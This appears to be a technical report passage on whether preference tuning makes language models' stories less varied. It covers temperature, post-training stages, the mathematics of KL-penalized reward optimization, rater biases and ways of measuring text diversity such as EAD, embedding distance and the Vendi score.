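# Creative Homogenization in Preference-Tuned Language Models: How It Is Measured and Whether It Matters

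## Preference tuning and the kinds of homogenization

Creative homogenization in language models is a fall in the variety of the stories, poems and ideas they produce. A common explanation is preference tuning, the part of training in which a model learns from judgments about which of two or more answers is better. Chatbots do seem to tell similar stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using five prompts similar to "Write a story", and found at least one of 11 words in 88.3% of them. The words are three names (Elias, Mara, Elara), seven occupations (keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian, conductor) and "lighthouse".

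That number alone is not evidence about preference tuning, because all four models were finished assistants that had gone through several kinds of training, and the experiment did not try the same prompts on a version that had skipped the preference stage. Whether outputs are alike, whether preference tuning made them alike, and whether the likeness matters are separate questions. The 88.3% bears only on the first, and even there it needs a baseline. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) treats homogenization as a process in which probability shifts toward outputs that resemble each other more. Measuring that shift requires a starting point, which might be human fiction, an older model, or the same model earlier in its training. Only a comparison within one model's training gives much evidence about which part of the training was responsible.

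### How a model produces a story

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate a story, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If the software draws "Elias" as a character's name, the model computes the probabilities for every later token from text that includes that name.

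The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts the word after "So long and thanks for" from a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives each word a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities of 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". If the software always picks the most probable word, it produces the same text on every run. Drawing words at random according to their probabilities can produce many different stories from one prompt, but the stories can still be nearly identical if the probabilities are lopsided enough.

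Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less predictable. The software divides each score by the temperature before it applies the softmax, so that the probability of word *i* is

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where u(i) is the word's score, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they were. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 lifts "all" from 44% to 59%, a temperature of 0.1 lifts it to 95%, and a temperature of 10 brings the four words almost level, between 23% and 27%.

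A user can make repetitive stories more varied by raising the temperature, but only to a limited extent. Changing the temperature from 1 to τ raises the odds between any two words to the power 1/τ. Suppose a model favours "Elias" over the only other candidate name by 99 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to the square root of 99, about 10 to 1, so Elias still appears in about ten of every eleven stories. Higher temperatures would vary the name more, but they would also make every other word choice more random, including the ones that keep the sentences grammatical. Each odd word is rare, but there are so many of them that, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, they come up often enough to produce weird sentences.

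Sampling settings therefore matter to any comparison. A low temperature will make any model look repetitive, and a gap in variety between two models means little if the experimenters sampled them differently. Outsiders can't set the temperature of some recent models. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, notes that GPT-5 no longer accepts a temperature, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, lists the setting as removed from Claude Opus 4.7.

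### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if the prompt were part of a list of quiz questions. The further training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training, which Lambert divides into three methods.

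In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses, using the same objective as in pretraining. This stage doesn't involve comparing answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later recipes, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other language models such as GPT-4o.

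**Preference tuning** trains a language model on comparisons between answers. People, or another model standing in for them, look at several answers to the same prompt and mark which are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these judgments to predict how much people would like a given answer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Both methods use feedback on whole responses, including examples of what to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works token by token.

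**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) contrasts this with preference tuning, which uses a learned judge instead of a program.

Only one of these methods uses preferences. If an assistant produces fewer kinds of story than its base model did, the cause may be preference tuning, training on a million example answers in much the same voice, long training on mathematics problems, or some interaction among the stages. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant shows only the combined effect of all the training in between.

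Mode collapse, the concentration of a model's probability on a few kinds of output, can appear without RLHF. A post on the forum LessWrong, "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", described odd behaviours in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. The correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, recalls months of conversations with dozens of people about behaviours "due to RLHF" in which nobody objected. OpenAI's documentation later described the actual method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The post's author continued to think that RLHF causes mode collapse too.

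Preferences can still influence a model indirectly, which qualifies that conclusion. The labelers' ratings were human judgments of quality, although they did not compare answers. In the discussion under the correction, a commenter also reported that Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had told them the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, few if any of them base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning on their samples could have copied a narrowness that RLHF had created.

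Routes like this are now common. Most of Tülu 3's example answers came from models that had already been fully trained as assistants. Many developers use rejection sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of many candidate answers for use as SFT data. The training recipe for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ends with a round of reinforcement learning that mixes checkable problems with preference-based rewards. So a narrowing that appears at the SFT stage may be an indirect effect of preference tuning, and a stage labeled "reinforcement learning" may or may not involve preferences.

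A better test compares checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved after each training stage. Few developers release them, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models that goes through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, with a side branch that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes another open model, Apertus 1.5, which goes through reinforcement learning before DPO. Comparing the two orders helps separate the effect of a stage from the effect of being last.

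Comparing checkpoints still leaves some difficulties. A base model given the prompt "Write a story" may produce a story, a list of writing exercises, or a forum thread. Some of its extra variety is therefore failure to do the task, which the training was meant to remove.

### Within a model, between models, across writers

"Homogenization" can refer to at least three quantities. Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to the same prompt differ. Between-model similarity is how alike different models' answers are. Collective diversity is the variety in a body of work by many writers, some or all of whom may have had help from a model. Both *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) argue for separating repetition within a model from similarity between models.

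Suppose three models each write 100 stories, and 300 people each submit one of these stories, unedited, to the same magazine. The table gives the approximate chance that two stories picked at random have heroes with the same name.

| | Same model | Different models | Whole pile at the magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model has its own fixed name: Elias, Mara or Elara | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Every model draws evenly from the same three names | 33% | 33% | 33% |
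| Every model always uses Elias | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When each model has its own fixed name, every model repeats itself completely and no two models agree. An editor who sees only the pile can't tell this apart from a case where every model uses all three names in the same proportions, because the pile would look the same. A writer who wants a new name would need to switch models in the first case, but in the second, asking the same model again would work just as well.

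Whether the 300 people's writing counts as homogenized depends on what they would have written alone. If they would have chosen evenly among a hundred names, the chance that any two of them chose the same name would have been 1%, and using the models raised it to 33%. If most of them had used the same model, the figure would be even higher. Real writers also edit, reject and rewrite what a model gives them, so researchers can't measure collective diversity from model outputs alone.

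The answer can also depend on which feature is examined. In the stories Hamilton and Mimno studied, the most common names differ between models, but lighthouses appear in stories from all four. For this reason, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* recommends also separating what the models write about from how they write it.

Preference tuning acts on one model at a time, so its most direct effect should be a drop in within-model diversity from one checkpoint to the next. Similarity between companies' models is harder to attribute to preference tuning, because it could come from similar preference data, similar web text early in training, or one company's use of another's outputs as example answers.

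### Diversity, quality and creativity

Diversity is a property of a set of works, while quality is a property of each individual work. A program that printed random letters would score very high on most measures of diversity, but its output would be useless. If a model sent the same superb story to everyone, its output would have no diversity, but readers would have no complaint because each would see only one copy.

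*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net that blames RLHF and similar methods for the narrowing of outputs, argues that post-training often greatly improves the default output, while the loss of variety is visible only across a large collection. This may explain why the narrowing is easy to miss, since a user who asks for one story sees only the improvement. The page's definition of mode collapse covers losses after "RLHF or instruction-tuning", but a claim about what causes the loss has to distinguish between these two stages.

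The creativity of a single work is separate from how varied a group of works is. People usually call a story creative when it is both good and new to them, and a story can be both even if the model has generated the same story for thousands of others. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly allows that when people write with a model's help, individual creative performance may rise while diversity across the group falls. Higher ratings for AI-assisted stories are therefore not evidence against homogenization, and stories that resemble each other are not necessarily bad.

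*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that the value of variety depends on the purpose of the task. Variation is an error when the question is "What is the capital of France?" but necessary for brainstorming. Some requests need both consistency and variety. In Dhingra's example, a model asked about managing severe chronic pain should be consistent about drug interactions and safe doses but offer a range of treatments. Sameness is harder to defend in stories, because a request for a story has no correct answer. The amount of variety needed still depends on who is asking, since a parent who wants one bedtime story needs none and a publisher who commissions five hundred needs a great deal.

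## Why preference tuning should narrow output: the theory

RLHF trains a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. If that were the only goal, the language model would do best by always giving the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". Even a tiny difference in score is enough to cause it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give an example in which raters split 51 to 49 between two answers. An accurate reward model scores the preferred answer slightly higher, and a language model that only maximizes reward never gives the other.

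Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty keeps the text fluent and limits how far training can exploit mistakes in the reward model. How much variety remains depends on the balance between reward and penalty.

### The optimum

Take a single prompt. Let y be a possible answer, r(y) its reward, π0(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and π(y) the probability that the model in training gives it. Training tries to maximize

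J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π0(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is zero when the two models' probabilities match for every answer and grows as they differ more. β sets the weight of this penalty.

To find the best π, write r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β) and merge the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

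The quantities π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

J then equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*, which is also the optimum for DPO.

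Suppose a prompt allows four plots, and treat each plot as a single answer. With β = 0.1, the optimum is as follows.

| Plot | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β), relative to plot A | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

One measure of variety is the effective number of plots, the exponential of the entropy −Σ p ln p. It would be 4 if all four plots were equally likely and 1 if the model always produced the same one. Here it falls from 3.6 to 2.1. With β = 1 it would fall only to 3.4, and with β = 0.01 plot A would appear in 99.997% of the stories. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

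If all four plots earned the same reward, exp(r/β) would cancel out, leaving the mix at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 whatever the value of β. Training can even widen the mix. If the rewards were reversed, rising from 0.7 for plot A to 1.0 for plot D, the effective number of plots at β = 0.2 would increase from 3.6 to almost 4. So a KL-penalized reward narrows output when acceptable stories earn different rewards and those differences either favor what was already common or are large compared with β.

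### Does the optimum count as collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common training settings make the optimum itself narrow, so that better optimization would not help. Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, a and b:

ln[π*(a)/π*(b)] = ln[π0(a)/π0(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

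If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, a small difference in reward has an exponential effect on their relative probability after tuning. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a setting GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the better answer becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between the two answers, so the rarer one stays rarer. Many researchers had blamed narrow output on the direction of the KL divergence, because the version used in RLHF has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues find that swapping the two models inside the penalty gives a different formula for the optimum, which can be just as concentrated.

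Unequal rewards combined with a small β reduce variety, while equal rewards only preserve whatever imbalance the reference model already had. GX-Chen and colleagues count the second case as a failure too, because they call a distribution "multimodal" only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. But preserving an existing imbalance can't explain a fall in variety from one checkpoint to the next.

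*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Since exp(r/β) is always positive, any answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability at the optimum, and the paper describes this as avoiding mode collapse. The mathematics is right, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. In the example above with β = 0.01, plot B would appear about once in 29,000 stories and plot D about once in 40 trillion. This report defines mode collapse as concentration on a few kinds of output, so the example counts as collapse. The result is still useful in practice because it means the model may still be able to write plot D, and a different prompt might elicit it.

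### When raters prefer the familiar

The worked example gave the highest reward to the plot that was already the most common. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect this pattern in real preference data. Raters tend to favor conventional text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed text to be truer and better.

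To put the bias into the formula, they use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π0(y) + noise,

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

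If α equals β, the exponent is 2. If the four plots are also equally good, squaring their reference probabilities and rescaling gives 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and the effective number of plots drops from 3.6 to 2.9. The effect resembles sampling at a temperature of 0.5, but it applies to whole answers rather than one token at a time. It should be especially strong for stories, because many different stories can be about equally good, and familiarity then determines which ones the model favors.

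The exponent relies on the simplifying assumption that the reference model in the penalty is also the base model used to measure typicality. When the reference is a fine-tuned checkpoint, the formula multiplies the probabilities of two different models, and the result is no longer a simple power.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. In these pairs, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in relative probability raised an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating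 by 42% to 47%. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence that raters of chatbot answers favor predictable text, but weaker evidence that they do so regardless of quality, because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. Fiction also has no obvious equivalent of HelpSteer's correctness ratings.

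The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For answers of 200 tokens, the equivalent α for the whole text is about 0.003. That makes the exponent roughly 1.03 at β = 0.1, rather than the 6.7 that 0.57 would give, and 1.3 at β = 0.01. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the exponent of 2 in the example is larger than the HelpSteer data would support for answers of that length.

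A second test in the same paper used four preference datasets and five base models. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. Those pairs were not matched for quality, so some of the agreement may arise because well-written answers are both better and more probable.

The straight-line relation between reward and log-probability can't hold everywhere either. *Is the Judge Its Twin* (2026) cites earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the probability range, so the most predictable text is not the best. Developers often use models in place of human raters, and if post-training made those models rate predictable writing more highly, each generation could pass a stronger bias on to the next. The paper found that post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely raised their ratings of predictable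 writing when they acted as judges.

### When raters disagree

A reward model can also narrow output by turning a divided vote into a nearly unanimous one. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the fitted rewards must differ by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. At the optimum with β = 0.1, A is then e^(1.39/0.1), or about a million, times as likely as B if the reference model favored neither. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that, in general, the optimum raises the raters' shares to the power 1/β. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

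| Raters who prefer A | Share of A at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The effect on near-ties depends heavily on β. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the trained model will use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even when people have no strong preference between them. For a 51–49 split, this is true at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.1, and an exact tie would stay a tie.

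They trace the problem to the KL penalty, which combines an entropy term that rewards variety with a cross-entropy term that rewards answers the reference model finds likely. A single β controls both, so a developer who lowers it to let the model move further from the reference also weakens the reward for variety. As an example, they asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Both sample stories they print are about a Dr. Amelia looking after an ailing father.

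Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes desirable. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that was random error. If so, favoring the majority removes mistakes. Disagreement about stories is more likely to reflect taste. If 60% of readers like hopeful endings and 40% like bleak ones, a model that gives 98% of its stories hopeful endings exaggerates the majority's taste without correcting any mistakes.

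Xiao and colleagues identify a different source of imbalance, which persists even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The optimum reproduces the raters' split only when β = 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. If raters are evenly divided but the reference model favors A by 90 to 10, the optimum also favors A by 90 to 10. When the reference model almost never gives B, raters' support for B makes almost no difference, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. When they drew random pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's relative probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more even. They suspect that differences in length explain part of this, since every additional token lowers an answer's probability.

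The tuned model inherits this bias from the reference model, so the bias better explains why the model fails to match human variety than why it loses variety during preference tuning. Developers also cannot simply discard the reference model. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a reward for entropy alone, OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural text. The perplexity of its output, a measure of how improbable the words are on average, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF.

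Minority preferences can also be lost earlier, when developers fit the reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model fitted to several groups of raters learns an average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. They tested this with GPT-2 and movie reviews, using simulated preferences in which an 80% majority favored positive reviews and a 20% minority favored short ones. After RLHF, the model's reviews were very positive but longer than the minority wanted.

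In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with conflicting tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the minority group's choices 70% of the time. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, that fell to 42%, so the reward model scored the minority's preferred answer lower more often than not. The optimization step would magnify that error.

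Comparisons also omit how much each rater cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that a reward model fitted to raters with different preferences acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. In the paper's example, preference learning gives too little weight to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, even though this information matters a great deal to a minority of students. A story that a few readers love and most find slightly dull would be scored too low for the same reason.

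### Before training reaches the optimum

All of these results describe the point at which training would end if it were perfect and ran long enough. Developers usually stop earlier, and the route matters too. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a simplified model that chooses directly among a few outcomes. As training proceeds, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

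p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j),

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two plots both earn 0.5 more than average, and the model tells one 40% of the time and the other 20%. The first term is 0.2 and the second 0.1, so the more common plot pulls further ahead even though the rewards are equal.

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is too strong for preference tuning as developers practice it. Their equation describes training on reward alone, and they accept that a KL penalty opposes the drift. The drift also occurs only if some outcomes earn less reward than others. If every plot earned the same reward, each a would be zero and there would be no drift.

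An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that this kind of drift is real. They trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, rewarding both numbers equally and nothing else. The optimum would keep the model's original mix of the two, but all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the model had favored before training. The task has a checkable answer and involves no human preferences, so reinforcement learning on mathematics problems could narrow output in the same way.

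### Size, stage and plot

The theory gives no reliable estimate of how much a real model's output should narrow. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.01 cuts the effective number of plots from 3.4 to almost exactly 1, and few outsiders know a commercial model's β, its reward scale or when its training stopped. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model with two standard algorithms. On creative questions, they found much less narrowing than the 10^43 in their formula might suggest. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, well within the margin of error. Diversity of word sequences rose from 0.41 to about 0.50.

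The theory gives some reason to expect preference tuning to behave differently from SFT. SFT trains a model to match the distribution of the example answers, not to maximize a reward. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, as in the earlier comparison of heroes' names. They prove that SFT can leave this chance too high or too low when there are few examples, but that the error shrinks toward zero as the model approaches the distribution of the examples. In their tests on survey questions, three of four models initially gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did. After enough fine-tuning on human answers, the ratio was close to 1 for all four.

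More preference data would not have the same effect, because majority amplification and typicality bias are present even with unlimited data. But SFT output is only as varied as the training examples, and other assistants often write those. The theory therefore doesn't determine which stage narrows a given model most, and Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that this varies between model families.

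Whether plots narrow is a further question, because the formula applies to complete texts. Thousands of different texts can share a plot, and adding up their probabilities gives

P*(plot) ∝ P0(plot) × average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's texts with that plot.

A reward model that responds only to prose style would make the wording more uniform. If every plot had the same spread of well and badly written versions, the average would be the same for each plot, and the mix of plots would not change. The range of plots would narrow only if rewards differed between plots, either because raters cared about plot or because some plots tended to come with prose they liked. When β is small, each plot's average depends mostly on its best-scoring versions, so a plot could become rare because the reference model seldom wrote it exceptionally well, even if raters did not dislike it.

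## How the diversity of texts is measured

Preference tuning can affect wording and plot differently, so whether researchers notice a narrowing depends on what they measure. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate this with two sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The first set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The second has five ways to say that nothing much happened, such as "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Both sets vary in form (how the replies are worded), but only the first varies in content.

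### Counting word sequences

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a pooled set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its score for single words is 0.8. The score falls as texts get longer, because common words such as "the" recur. A model that writes long stories therefore looks more repetitive than one that writes short stories, even if both choose words in the same way.

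Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for length with the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD). They divide the number of different words, N, by the number that would turn up if every word were a random draw from a vocabulary of V equally likely words:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]),

where C is the total number of words. With a vocabulary of 30,522, a random sample of 100,000 words would contain about 29,400 different ones, so EAD divides by 29,400 instead of 100,000. For sixteen stories of 500 words each, the divisor is about 7,000 instead of 8,000, a much smaller correction. Real texts use some words far more than others, so they start repeating much sooner than the formula assumes. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed level with length on film subtitles and Reddit posts but still fell on Twitter posts.

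The researchers also asked crowd workers to rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue systems. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with these ratings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.42 for the original score and 0.62 for EAD. On film subtitles, the difference was only 0.62 to 0.65. Ten systems are too few for a precise comparison, and the researchers had dropped raters whose scores were too far from the average.

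N-gram counts remain insensitive to content even after a correction for length, so five differently worded ways of saying "nothing happened" can score as well as five different answers. Pooling the texts also mixes two kinds of repetition, because a set scores low if its stories share phrases or if each story repeats its own phrases.

### Comparing meanings

To compare content, researchers usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual measure of diversity is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts.

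This average can move in the opposite direction from EAD. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the base version of Olmo 3 with a finished version that reasons before it answers. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the finished model varies its wording but expresses much the same content. The base model may also have scored low on EAD because it repeated itself within stories, as base models often do at low temperatures such as the 0.6 used in this experiment.

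Another approach uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which predicts whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) combines these predictions into a diversity score for a set of replies. Contradictions raise the score and entailments lower it. This method can detect the difference between the replies above, since "Pretty much everything" contradicts "Not much".

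This measure suits fiction less well. Two stories about different people don't describe the same events, but a classifier might treat a keeper named Elias and a keeper named Mara as a contradiction even if the plots match. In the experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, stories from all the finished models scored above 1, meaning that contradictions outweighed entailments. This included stories from models whose embedding distance had fallen by more than half. On questions about contested values, the researchers could not tell whether a high score reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence.

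### The Vendi score

Average distance can also understate increases in variety, whichever embedding is used. Suppose a large collection of stories is divided into equal groups, where stories in the same group are identical and stories in different groups have no similarity. The average distance is about 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling of the number of groups adds less to the score. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a measure that would give 2, 4 and 8 for these collections. It is an effective number of texts, similar to the effective number of plots in the worked example of preference tuning.

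To calculate it for n texts, put the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. With a suitable similarity function, such as cosine similarity, the eigenvalues λ of this matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so one can treat them like probabilities. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λ(i) ln λ(i)).

For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, the matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Their entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, and e^0.325 is 1.38, so the pair counts as 1.38 different texts. Two identical texts would count as 1, and two with a similarity of 0 would count as 2.

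The Vendi score also reflects combinations of features that average distance does not. For example, suppose four stories are each set in a lighthouse or a bakery and have a happy or a sad ending, and the similarity of two stories is the share of these features they have in common. If two are happy lighthouse stories and two are sad bakery stories, the average distance is 0.67 and the Vendi score is 2. If the stories cover all four combinations, the average distance stays the same but the Vendi score rises to 2.83.

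The score depends on the number of texts. When every pair has a similarity of 0.8, two texts score 1.38, sixteen score 2.69 and a hundred score 4.09, so comparisons need sets of the same size. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score with a parameter, called the order, that sets how much weight rare items get. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. The two texts in the worked example score 1.90 at order 0.1 and 1.11 at infinite order. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates, alongside a measure of quality.

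None of these refinements can make up for a poor similarity function. Karouzos and colleagues calculated their Vendi scores from the same embeddings as their average distances, so agreement between the two measures is not independent evidence.

### Tests against human judgment

Tevet and Berant tested several measures on sets of texts whose content diversity they had controlled. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible, then picked one of their own responses and rephrased it five times. The table shows how accurately each measure separated the two kinds of set with the best possible cutoff, compared with 50% for guessing.

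| | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Embedding distance | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings measured content diversity better than n-grams did, but partly because they also picked up differences in wording. On a harder collection, where n-gram diversity was unrelated to content diversity, embedding distance and the other neural measures did substantially worse.

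Tevet and Berant also varied the sampling temperature. Distinct n-grams correlated with temperature more strongly than human ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 against 0.69 to 0.81. This suggests that a higher temperature mostly changes wording, which is another reason to doubt that it fixes repetitive plots. Human ratings also had problems in pilot studies, where people underestimated the diversity of poor responses and struggled to rate sets of more than ten. Language models can rate diversity too. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), their ratings matched those of expert annotators 80.6% of the time. Both papers mostly concern very short texts, and a measure that works on single sentences may fail on whole stories.

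*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* tests a newer embedding model on full chatbot answers. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt and three annotators rating each pair. They rated overall similarity from 1 to 5, and a day later rated similarity of meaning and of form separately. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings and 0.140 with the form ratings, and the correlation with form was not statistically significant.

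Two answers explaining what a linear graph is have an embedding similarity of 0.852, but in one, each end point has a single connection, while in the other, every point has two. The first answer is also much longer and uses headings and lists. Annotators gave the pair average ratings of 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

Comparing answers sentence by sentence worked better than comparing embeddings of whole answers, even though both methods used the same embedding model. For each sentence in one answer, the researchers found the most similar sentence in the other and averaged these similarities. They then did the same in the opposite direction and took the harmonic mean of the two averages. The resulting score had a correlation of 0.606 with judged similarity in meaning. The whole-answer method probably did worse because the embedding of a whole answer mostly captures its topic, which two answers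 to the same prompt nearly always share.

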